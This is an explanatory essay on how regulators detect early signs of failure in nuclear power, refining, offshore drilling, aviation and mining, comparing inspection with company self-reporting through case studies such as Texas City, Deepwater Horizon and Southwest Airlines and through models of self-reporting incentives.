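# Government Inspection and Company Self-Reporting as Ways to Detect Early Signs of Failure

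## What precursors, safety indicators and inspections are

In industries such as nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacturing, a single accident can kill many people. Governments regulate these industries partly by looking for the smaller failures that often come before a large one, such as a valve that sticks, an alarm that fails to sound, or a flight crew that misreads an instruction but lands safely. Safety engineers call these failures precursors. A regulator can learn of them from its own inspectors, from the company, or from data it gathers without going through the company. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, now pose the same problem, with systems that change much faster than a reactor does.

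The US National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists disasters that followed missed signals, including the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Concorde crash. It also warns that hindsight makes catching precursors look easier than it is, because after an accident people tend to think that anyone watching should have seen it coming.

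### What counts as a precursor

A precursor is an event or a degraded condition that would or could have led to a serious accident if other things had also gone wrong. One example is a backup diesel generator at a nuclear plant that has a bad part and would not start. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, and the pumps that carry the heat away need electricity, which the diesel generators should supply if the grid fails. While the grid is up, nobody needs the generator. The reactor runs normally and nothing in the control room looks wrong, but the plant is closer to an accident than its operators believe. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* describes a similar failure at the Calvert Cliffs 1 reactor, where foreign material got into an emergency diesel generator and caused it to trip.

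The bad part is a latent condition, meaning a fault that has no visible effect until something else fails or somebody needs the equipment. Latent conditions can come from a design decision, a construction defect or an unworkable procedure, and they can lie dormant for years. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, borrows a model from James Reason, a writer on accidents. Each safeguard is a barrier with holes in it, and a major accident happens when holes in several barriers line up. The guide adds that one large hole in a critical barrier may be enough. In this model, a precursor is a hole, or an event that has already passed through some of the barriers.

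An accident differs from a precursor in that the whole sequence of events occurs; for example, the grid fails, the generator does not start, and the fuel overheats. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, an almost complete sequence that one more event would have turned into an accident. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood its instructions and narrowly avoided a mountain. The crew reported it and United alerted its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board. Many people use "near miss" more loosely, for any failure that did no harm.

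Precursors and rule violations can occur separately. If the generator's part was defective when it left the factory, there is a precursor, though perhaps nobody at the plant broke a rule. The *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scores events by how much they raised the probability of damage to a reactor core, including some where the agency identified no deficiency in the company's performance. A plant that tests its generator a week late has broken its operating rules, but if the generator then starts as it should, there was no hole in the barrier. The American rule on event reports, eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*, exempts this case from reporting.

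### Three channels

Self-reporting covers every channel through which the regulated company supplies the information. These channels include performance indicators, which are numbers the company reports regularly as a measure of its safety; event reports, each covering one failure or incident; self-audits; and voluntary disclosures. The people who produce the information know the equipment and are at the plant all the time, but they work for the company that will bear the consequences of the report.

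The timing depends on the company too. An American nuclear operator has 60 days to file an event report after someone discovers the event, so a generator fault that nobody has noticed is missing from the record without any report being late. Some discovered faults may also go unreported. Under one clause, an operator need not report the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available to do the job, so that clause may not require a report on a failed generator if another was working. Another clause may still require one if the plant ran in a condition that its operating rules prohibit. A required report must include the cause of each failure, if known, and how the failure was discovered, which helps show which channel found it.

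Event reports take far more of the company's time than the government's. The NRC estimated in 2023 that each one takes the company about 80 hours, 64 to prepare and 16 for record-keeping. At the agency's rate of $290 an hour, this comes to roughly $23,000 a report, or $5.8 million a year for the 250 reports the agency expected from the whole industry. NRC staff spend about an hour on each report looking for lessons that apply to other plants, and the agency's regional inspectors spend at most eight hours following it up.

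An inspection is an examination of a site, a system or a set of records by government officials, and it can happen before anything has visibly gone wrong. An inquiry that officials open because of a particular event, complaint or anomaly is usually called an investigation. An audit is a structured check, by officials or a third party, of a company's claims and practices against a standard. A finding is a deficiency that an inspector or auditor formally records.

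The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts routine inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. At the same $290 an hour, that costs nearly $600,000 per site, excluding any investigations. Resident inspectors, who are government inspectors stationed permanently at the plant, do part of the work, and teams visiting from regional offices do the rest. They inspect only samples. In fire protection, for example, the agency's staff proposed lowering the range from 16–24 samples to 12–20. This was part of a much larger reduction. NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) gives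 the new total as 1,245 hours a year.

The third channel is data that the regulator collects itself. An environmental agency might put an air monitor outside a refinery fence, or a safety agency might search hospital records for injuries that a product could have caused. Such data can arrive continuously, and before the company knows that anything is wrong. The cost is mainly equipment and analysts, so monitoring one more site may add little to it. The regulator gets a trace of the failure, such as a chemical in the air, and someone still has to work out the cause.

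The line between inspection and self-reporting is not always clear. The NRC spends about $1 million a year on contractors who maintain a searchable database and code event reports into it. The agency owns the database and can find patterns in it that no single operator could see, but every entry began as a company's report. Such a database therefore counts as self-reporting when the question is what companies fail to disclose.

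### Leading and lagging indicators

Companies and regulators usually sort performance indicators into leading and lagging ones. In the Health and Safety Executive guide, a leading indicator comes from routine checks that the activities safety depends on are being done as intended. A lagging indicator shows that a desired safety outcome has already failed. The guide recommends one of each for every important safeguard. It places indicators between formal audits, which can be too infrequent to detect rapid change, and a company's more frequent inspections of its own workplace.

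The line between the two kinds is less clear than the words suggest. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, went through the guide's examples and found three types of measure in them. For the backup generator they would be:

- the share of scheduled start-up tests that staff carried out on time;
- the share of those tests in which the generator failed to start;
- the number of times it failed to start when the plant needed it.

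Most people would call tests done on time a leading indicator and failures in use a lagging one. Failed tests are harder to classify because the guide's formal definition makes them leading, but one of its examples of a lagging indicator counts failures "either in use or during testing". In practice, a plant can score perfectly for testing on schedule while its generators fail half the tests.

Hopkins concluded that the label matters less than whether the events are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. A national regulator can sensibly track deaths per year across an industry. But one site may go decades without a death, so neither a run of years without deaths nor a single bad year shows much about how well its managers control the hazards. The managers have to count something more common, such as leaks. Hopkins added that some warning signs are too odd or ill-defined to count, and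 that companies should look for them anyway. This seems right, and it limits any set of indicators, because someone has to decide in advance what to count.

### Finding a fault and recognising it

Suppose a technician tests the generator and it does not start. The technician has found a fault, but catching the precursor also requires someone to recognize how serious the fault is. The technician may try again, get a start on the second attempt and log the test as a pass. Or a supervisor may see that the other generators have the same part, and that a grid failure last month would have left the plant without power. If people find 80 percent of the faults and recognize the seriousness of half of those, they catch 40 percent. Sending out more inspectors will not help with the faults that people found but dismissed.

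The space shuttle Columbia is the standard example of the second step going wrong. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and pierced the heat protection on the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. The National Academy of Engineering recounts that NASA had observed foam strikes on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable images, and had documented and analysed them. Two outside researchers had concluded ten years earlier that the chance of a fatal strike was high enough to merit attention. But as shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers stopped treating the strikes as warnings and came to regard them as normal.

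A precursor that ends without an accident is ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that something failed and that the system survived the failure. People can disagree in good faith about which matters more. Identifying precursors also takes a lot of work. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how reviewers for the first report of the US nuclear precursor programme went through about 19,400 event reports and identified 169 precursors, relying a good deal on their own judgement.

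### Two errors and an unknown total

A system for reporting precursors can go wrong in two ways. A missed precursor is a significant failure that nobody reports, or that is reported but not taken seriously. A false alarm is a report of something that posed no real risk. Reducing one usually increases the other. The National Academy of Engineering committee argued that if the threshold for reporting is high, significant events go unreported, especially those that nobody anticipated when writing the definition of what to report. If the threshold is low, reports can overwhelm the staff who must read them, and people may come to see little value in the system. The committee thought that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies.

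False alarms are easier to see than missed precursors, because a false alarm leaves a report that a reviewer can investigate and close, while a missed precursor stays hidden unless an accident or a later check exposes it. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of precursors a regulator sees is the true number multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of existing failures that a channel finds. From the count alone, the regulator can't tell whether ten reports in a year mean that ten things went wrong and the company found them all, or that a hundred went wrong and it found a tenth. A company that starts looking harder will also appear to get worse, because it will find and report more of its failures.

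The number of problems recorded by American nuclear inspectors has changed for reasons unrelated to the condition of the reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides its minor findings into those its inspectors identified and those that became apparent because they affected the plant's equipment or operation. Findings by inspectors fell steeply between 2015 and 2020 and then rose again, while the number of the second kind changed much less. The agency's staff attribute the low point in 2020 to the pandemic, which limited inspection, and part of the earlier fall to new guidance and training on which problems were too small to record.

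In the same paper, the staff treat other falling counts as good news. Precursors have declined by about 60 percent over 25 years and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, and the staff cite both as reasons to inspect less. The decline in shutdowns is fairly convincing, since a reactor cannot stop suddenly without people noticing. The decline in precursors is less certain because many are degraded conditions, like the dead generator, that are counted only after somebody finds and reports the fault. The staff plausibly attribute the improvement to better maintenance and modifications that made plants safer, and the decline may well be mostly genuine, but the count alone cannot confirm that.

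A second channel helps only if it can detect failures that the first one misses. An inspector who reads the same test log as the plant's own staff may overlook the same misrecorded test, and a monitor at the fence will not detect an idle generator. Before deciding how much to spend on each channel, a regulator needs to know which failures only that channel catches.

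## How company safety indicators miss a developing failure

To turn plant failures into a performance indicator for managers or a regulator, people have to notice each failure, classify it, record it, report it and compare the total with a limit. Failures can be lost at every step, even if nobody lies. If each of the five steps keeps 80 percent of the failures that reach it, only about a third of the original failures are counted in the indicator.

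### One failure at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. For three hours they pumped liquid in while none flowed out. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and hot flammable liquid poured into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid overflowed and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the accident for two years, and its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes each step of the failure.

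The tower had come close to this many times. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Above that range the gauge could not show how full the tower was.

The refinery's computers stored the readings, but managers did not review them and operators did not report them. BP had not trained its control-room operators on the dangers of overfilling a tower, so an operator who had seen the level go off the scale before without harm had little reason to think of it as a failure.

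Even an alert operator would have had trouble classifying it, because BP's list of safe operating limits included a maximum pressure for this tower but no maximum liquid level. Federal rules required upper and lower limits, but an off-scale start-up broke no limit on BP's list. BP also had a computer program that logged how often and for how long each unit ran outside its limits. Refinery managers cited the program in reports to headquarters as an important control on risk, but nobody had ever activated the feature that was supposed to send the results to operations managers.

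CSB found that the drum with the open stack had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, including two fires and six releases of flammable vapor at or near ground level. Refinery staff logged five of the eight as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any company database. They investigated only two as safety incidents. The "environmental release" label was accurate, but someone counting safety incidents would not have found the events logged under it.

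Three major accidents at BP's Texas City refinery killed three people in 2004, but the regular safety reports to the company's senior executives and board did not mention the accidents.

### Injury rates and major accidents

BP's managers closely watched a safety measure called the recordable injury rate. A common version adds up deaths, injuries that keep people off work or on lighter duties, and injuries that need more than first aid. It multiplies the total by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked, which gives roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year.

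By this measure Texas City was doing well. In July 2004 the site told a visiting BP chief executive that its rate was the "best ever". On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance had started so well it might be the best ever.

The rate was probably accurate, but it mostly measured falls, cuts and dropped tools. A company can reduce these with protective equipment and stricter work rules. Preventing an explosion depends on things like working gauges, pipes of the right thickness and relief systems of the right size. Engineers call this process safety, as distinct from personal safety.

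The good figures also seem to have discouraged intervention. According to the CSB, a BP vice-president said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, found the same problem at all five of BP's American refineries. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes the panel as saying that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety.

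The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. Inspections might have caught dangers that injury rates missed, but OSHA was using the same rates to decide where to inspect. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there over two decades.

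A similar failure happened offshore five years later, on April 20, 2010, when the crew of the Deepwater Horizon lost control of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The contractor Transocean operated the drilling rig for BP. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17. CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) recounts that executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low injury rate.

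The table of indicators available to BP's managers for the Gulf in 2009 recorded no workforce deaths and very few injuries that kept anyone off work. It also had rows for overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risk, and closure of the actions that followed from those assessments. BP had labeled these leading indicators, but the rows contained no numbers.

Transocean paid its executives partly on injury rates and similar measures, and told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety". The figures could support this claim because the injury rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. In a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, 11 deaths would add less than 0.06 to the rate. Transocean's target for 2009 had been 0.82, and its rate for 2010 was 0.74. The formula for the safety part of the bonus gave a payout of 115 percent,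 which the board's pay committee cut to 67 percent because of the deaths. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

The CSB lists several more plants that had serious accidents despite good injury records. A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million working hours without an injury that made anyone miss work before explosions killed 23 people in 1989. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven people in 2010. These cases show that a good injury rate does not rule out a disaster. But investigators studied these plants after the accidents, and many plants with low injury rates never explode, so the cases can't show whether plants with good rates have fewer disasters than plants with bad ones. That would take a comparison of both kinds.

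### Why a quiet year means little

Events such as fires, explosions and large releases are the right things to count, but at a single plant, counting them raises the same problem that Hopkins saw in counting deaths. The problem is severe even when every entry is correct.

Suppose a plant averages one reportable event every two years, or 0.5 a year. Its maintenance then deteriorates and the rate doubles to 1 a year. If events happen independently, the chance of a year with none is e^(−r), where r is the yearly rate.

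| Events in the year | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| One | 30% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

Although the plant has become twice as dangerous, it still has more than a one-in-three chance of recording no incidents for the year. Someone who initially thought the two incident rates equally likely should, after one year without incidents, put the chance of the lower rate at 62 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take six such years in a row, and few plants stay the same for that long.

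Setting an alarm at two events does not help much. If 10 of 100 such plants had deteriorated, the alarm would go off in a typical year at about eight of the healthy plants and about three of the deteriorated ones. The regulator would make most of its follow-up visits to healthy plants and miss about seven of the ten deteriorated ones.

The drum at Texas City had an incident rate in this range. Eight incidents in 11 years is about 0.7 a year, so even with perfect records, roughly half of all years would have passed without one. The tower level was far more informative. If the level goes off the scale in three-quarters of start-ups, someone who checks any three start-ups has about a 98 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

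Common events also show change more clearly. CSB reports that loss-of-containment incidents at Texas City, mostly leaks, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance would typically move a count of 400 by about 20, so an increase of 208 is very unlikely to be luck. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, but equipment was also out of service more often over the same period, which suggests that much of the deterioration was real.

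The offshore equivalent of a leak is a kick, an inflow of fluid from the surrounding rock into the well. A kick means the first barrier against a blowout has failed and the crew must act. Transocean recorded 71 kicks across its rigs in 2009, enough for a company to track a trend. BP's table for the Gulf had no row for kicks, although they had occurred on several of the Transocean rigs working for BP.

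### When the number becomes the goal

An indicator can become less useful once people's pay or reputation depends on it, even if it measures the right thing often enough. At Texas City, managers tracked the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs that an audit had called for, that staff completed on time. The target was 90 percent. The reported share was 95 percent in 2002 and 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible noted that it had fallen since BP took the measure out of its bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have led staff to complete more tasks on time, or it may have led them to mark unfinished tasks as complete, in which case the 95 percent figure was too high. The figures fit either explanation, and only someone who inspected the repairs could have told which was right.

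At the same refinery, the performance records of the person in charge of evaluating operators showed that 100 percent of appraisals had taken place in 2003 and 2004. But an internal audit in 2004 found that only 25 percent of operators in the unit that later exploded were getting a yearly appraisal. CSB does not explain the gap. The records were not necessarily dishonest, since the person giving an appraisal may count a brief conversation as one when an auditor would not.

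Transocean required everyone on the Deepwater Horizon to submit a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Crew members told investigators that safety meetings focused on the number of cards submitted rather than their content. Some wrote unnecessary cards to meet the quota, which made real concerns harder to find, and some hesitated to write critical ones because a colleague might be punished. The cards also tended to capture visible hazards, such as missing safety glasses, and would not reveal a fault inside a valve on the seabed.

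Transocean's president, Steven Newman, saw part of the problem. In a September 2009 email, he complained that the company's leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. He proposed asking rig managers how many jobs had gone ahead without a planning discussion. They would obviously answer zero, and the useful question would be how they knew. That question is a good test for any indicator, though the number then serves mostly to start a conversation.

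Over time, these pressures can push nearly every site into the top band, as has happened with the indicators for American nuclear plants. Sites may really have improved, the threshold may always have been easy to meet, or staff may have learned which borderline events they don't have to count. Whatever the cause, if 97 of 100 plants get the best score, the regulator learns almost nothing from the scores about how those 97 differ.

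### Indicators in four tiers

After Texas City, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, to develop a standard set of process-safety indicators together with the steelworkers' union. The resulting document, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, is now in its third edition and sorts indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers releases of material with the gravest consequences, such as a death or a large fire.
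- Tier 2 covers releases with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to a safety system, for example when pressure passes its limit and a relief valve opens.
- Tier 4 covers the condition of the safeguards and of the management behind them, such as whether inspections and training happen on time.

The tiers form a pyramid, with a few serious events at the top and many small ones at the bottom. They address two of the faults above, because the indicators measure process safety and lower-tier events happen often enough to count. At Texas City, a liquid level above the range of the tower's gauge would have counted as a Tier 3 event if BP had set a limit for the level.

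API intends Tiers 1 and 2 for nationwide public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each plant. According to API slides, each company defines its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4. This is reasonable because plants have different safeguards, and a standard list would fit most of them badly. But the arrangement means that outsiders mainly see the rare events, which contain the least information about any one site, while data on the frequent ones stays inside the company and is hard to compare. The third edition requires companies to weight events by severity, which makes the rare counts slightly more informative.

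The British approach has a similar limit. Under the Health and Safety Executive guide, each site chooses indicators for its own safeguards, and the guide assumes that the company already has an appropriate safety management system. Texas City did not have one, and a site without such a system may also choose its indicators badly.

Testing whether the lower tiers predict serious events is harder than the pyramid suggests, because serious events are rare. If a typical site has a Tier 1 event once in ten years, a researcher who followed 100 sites for a year would have about ten events to work with. Pooling more sites would help, but sites measure different things in Tiers 3 and 4. Companies therefore have to do much of the testing themselves. *Process Safety Metrics*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, describes a CCPS workshop that teaches staff to check whether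 their own lower-tier indicators have any "leading value".

CSB did not settle the matter when it closed its recommendation, because it judged the standard by its contents and by how API drafted it (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022). CSB accepted the result even though the drafting committee lacked the regulators, environmental groups and outside scientists that CSB had hoped for. API's slides show that the three union members had withdrawn in August 2009, before the first edition came out. This does not make the indicators wrong, but companies chose most of what the public would see about them.

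The Deepwater Horizon blowout shows how a Tier 4 indicator can miss a fault even when it concerns the right equipment. The rig's blowout preventer was a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency. BP and Transocean tested it every week, so an indicator for "tests completed on schedule" would have shown a perfect record until the blowout. But the tests covered only the parts that the crew needed for daily drilling and could not reveal faults in the emergency system, including a miswired valve.

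Transocean's policy treated the blowout preventer as safety-critical and required a risk assessment for any change to it. CSB examined ten changes made between 2003 and 2009. Only four of the forms identified the equipment as safety-critical, and only four indicated that a risk assessment was necessary. Staff disabled the same automatic shut-off function three times, in 2006, 2008 and 2009, because it leaked. A count of completed forms would have included all ten changes, but someone had to read the forms together to see the pattern.

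### What indicators do well

Indicators are cheap because most of them come from records a plant already keeps. The plant can report them every month, while an inspection team may come once a year or less. Indicators with standard definitions also depend less on one person's judgment. Two inspectors may disagree about whether a plant's maintenance is poor, but they should agree about whether a release exceeded a given weight.

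The best argument for company safety indicators is that they let a regulator or a head office compare many sites at once, and Texas City supports this argument. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager showed colleagues that the site accounted for over 90 percent of the money BP's refineries had lost to process-safety failures that year, and 45 percent over five years. Texas City ranked 79th of 82 American refineries in an outside comparison of how much of the time equipment was available to run. At a meeting of BP's refining leaders in September, a presentation on process safety put the site in the high-risk category.

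Losses in dollars are an imperfect measure because they depend heavily on a few large accidents, and one fire that March had cost $30 million. Texas City was also an unusually complex refinery. But the figures pointed to the right site six months before the explosion, and producing them didn't require an inspector's visit. BP's leaders had useful indicators but gave more weight to the injury rate.

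The case against indicators is therefore weaker than it first appears from the accidents. A regulator that had received the leak counts, overdue repairs and equipment rankings for every refinery in the country would have had good reason to send inspectors to Texas City. It would still have needed the inspectors to find out that the tower had no level limit and that the alarm did not work, because no indicator covered either.

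It would also have depended on the refinery's staff to report what they knew. In a safety plan dated eight days before the explosion, they warned that the site would probably kill someone within 18 months. Another key risk they listed in the plan was that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

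## When companies report their own failures and when they hide them

The staff at Texas City kept quiet about incidents because they feared the consequences. Fear can also lead a company to report its failures, if it expects to suffer more for hiding them. Economists have worked out when that should happen, and aviation regulators have built reporting systems that partly depend on it.

### When reporting pays

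Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the standard model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Arun Malik had independently published a similar model for pollution in 1993. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that has broken a rule can report the violation or stay silent. If it reports, it pays a penalty r. If it stays silent, officials examine it with probability p, find the violation, and impose a larger penalty s. The company reports if r ≤ ps, that is, if the certain penalty is no larger than the expected one.

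Suppose a company is hiding a violation that officials have a 10 percent chance of finding, and the fine is $1 million if they do. Hiding it costs the company $100,000 on average, so the company should report it if the penalty for reporting is $100,000 or less. The discount for reporting therefore has to be at least 90 percent. A 50 percent discount would attract only companies that put their chance of getting caught at 50 percent or more.

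| Chance that officials find the violation | Highest penalty at which reporting pays | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | 50% |
| 10% | $100,000 | 90% |
| 1% | $10,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0 | $0 | 100% |

In the bottom row, the company gains nothing by reporting even if the regulator waives the whole fine, so any small cost will deter it. The cost of paperwork can deter reporting even when the chance of discovery is well above that level. A nuclear event report costs a company about $23,000 to prepare and file, more than twice the expected fine at a 1 percent chance of discovery. A regulator can compensate for rare inspections by raising the fine for failing to report, but only up to what the company can pay.

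A regulator learns of far more violations when companies have the right incentives to report them. If 200 of 1,000 companies have a violation and there is no self-reporting, inspectors who visit one company in ten will find about 20 violations. If the penalty for a reported violation is $100,000, all 200 companies report, and inspectors need to visit only 80 of the remaining 800. Deterrence is unchanged because breaking the rule costs a company as much on average as it did before. The regulator hears of ten times as many violations with 20 fewer visits, but it still has to make the other 80 because the risk of inspection is what leads companies to report.

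Self-reporting also adds processing costs, because the regulator has to deal with every violator, not just those it catches. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, with a 10 percent chance of inspection, self-reporting saves money only if an inspection costs more than nine times as much as collecting a penalty. Inspection costs seem likely to be that high for a refinery but not for a parking offense.

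Companies also have less reason to report when inspectors miss violations. If inspectors visit one site in ten and overlook half the violations there, the chance of discovery is 5 percent, and the highest penalty at which reporting pays falls to $50,000. Training inspectors to recognize faults should therefore increase reports as well as findings.

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds repairs to the model. Companies that report always clean up to the efficient degree, while companies that stay silent clean up only when they are caught. For precursors, the additional repairs may be worth more than the savings on inspection, because inspection alone would leave 180 of the 200 faults in the example above unrepaired.

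### What the model leaves out

Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people might not report truthfully in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small, and they thought it often was. People may underestimate the risk of getting caught or not realize that they have broken a rule. Some know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely. Discovery will often be unlikely for a latent condition, such as a bad part inside an idle generator.

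The simplest version also leaves out the cost of repairs. Suppose the regulator waives the fine for companies that report a fault but requires them to fix it. A company that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of paying for both the repair and the $1 million fine. Reporting is then cheaper only if the repair costs less than about $111,000. A company facing a $5 million repair would have a lower expected cost if it stayed silent. It might make the repair anyway to avoid an accident, but it could do so without reporting the fault, and other companies with the same part would not hear about it.

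Lawsuits and bad publicity discourage companies from reporting their failures, just as a higher penalty for reporting would. A regulator can waive its own fines, but it usually cannot stop an injured neighbor from suing or a customer from leaving.

Managers can weigh the penalties for reporting or hiding a failure only if they know about it. Looking for failures costs money, and a company that finds one must then either report it or hide it. If the law punishes violations the company knew about more harshly than those it didn't, a manager may prefer not to look. One remedy is to offer a larger penalty reduction to companies that find violations by auditing themselves. Under the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that finds a violation through a systematic self-audit can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. The reduction is only 75 percent if the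 company finds the violation some other way, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004).

The model also represents the company as one person. In practice, the company pays the fine, but the technician who made the mistake may lose their job, and the supervisor who would pass on the report may lose a bonus. A lower fine for self-reporting does little for either of them.

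### How aviation obtains reports

American aviation has dealt with this last problem by protecting individuals as well as companies. After the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, in which the crew repeated another airline's near miss, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their mistakes, but it recognized that people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes how the FAA asked the space agency NASA to act as a third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and takes confidential reports from anyone involved in flying, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

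According to *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the system receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The trade publication AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. Counts of reports like these do not measure the rate of failures.

FAA (2021) commits the agency not to use a report made to NASA, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action against anyone. The exceptions are accidents and crimes, and NASA passes on reports of those with the reporter's name attached. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

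The FAA can still act on a violation it learns of from a source other than the person's own report, but it will waive the penalty if that person has filed one and meets certain conditions. Under the conditions quoted by Rotor & Wing International, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years and must prove that they sent the report within ten days. The law firm Shackelford notes that the finding of a violation still stands when the penalty is waived.

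This makes a report a kind of insurance. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has a good reason to file, because a short form may prevent a license suspension. A pilot who is certain that nobody noticed gains nothing from the waiver. Many people presumably report out of professional duty, but some of the appeal of this "non-punitive" system comes from the FAA's power to punish.

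Airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which employees report safety problems to a committee that normally includes the company, the FAA and the employees' union. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not seek a penalty. The programs exclude reports involving deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, drug and alcohol use, or falsification.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs one such program for business and charter operators. Its mid-year review, Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), counts 760 reports on 432 events between January and June 2026. Of those reports, 703 were "sole-source", meaning the FAA had no independent evidence of what had happened. Without the program, the FAA would probably not have learned what was in more than nine out of ten of the reports. This is some of the clearest evidence that self-reporting can catch what inspection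 misses, although it comes from a program whose members chose to join.

The trend in the figures is harder to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* recorded 2,079 reports for all of 2025, so the first half of 2026 was well below that pace. The foundation had taken a fall in reports in 2025 as an encouraging sign of safer flying, but planned to watch for "reporting fatigue". When reports fell during the first half of 2025, it had warned that the cause might be fewer employees taking part. AIN thought this explanation more likely, because NASA was still receiving as many reports as ever. That is fairly weak evidence, since NASA receives reports from across aviation, while the foundation covers only a small part of it.

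*Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* (Prentice, 1999) traces the FAA's self-disclosure policy to March 1990, when the agency announced that it would forgo civil penalties against airlines that disclosed their own violations. To qualify, an airline must report an inadvertent violation before the FAA finds out, stop it at once, and put a lasting fix in place.

### Southwest Airlines

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this channel to tell the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fatigue cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made nearly 60,000 flights while the inspections were overdue. Under the rules, Southwest should have grounded them until mechanics had checked them. Instead, the airline flew them 1,451 more times over about nine days, and the FAA supervisor responsible for its maintenance allowed it. Mechanics later found cracks in six of the planes.

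The case became public a year later, after two FAA inspectors took their concerns outside the office. Both testified to Congress in April 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's local office had become too close to the airline. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

The self-reporting program worked as far as reporting went, since Southwest found a serious violation and disclosed it within days. But the FAA gives immunity in exchange for a repair, and the official responsible for checking that Southwest had made the repair did not check. For nine days the disclosure made things worse in one respect, because a known violation looked settled. The FAA later involved more senior people from both the agency and the airlines, which helps if one supervisor is too friendly with the company but helps less if the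 whole office is.

### Two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

Unlike Southwest, which told its regulator, Massey Energy kept some hazards out of the records that inspectors could read. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine regulator, concluded the next year that Massey had kept two sets of records. The law requires examiners to check working areas before each shift and record hazards in a book open to miners and inspectors. At Upper Big Branch, staff recorded some hazards only in a separate production and maintenance book meant for the company's own use.

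MSHA issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009, so a shortage of inspections does not explain this. But MSHA also found that surface staff warned people underground when inspectors arrived, giving them time to fix or hide problems. The model depends on the chance that an inspector finds the fault, and the warnings reduced that chance without reducing the number of visits. Honestly recording a hazard in the official book was also expensive, because it could stop production.

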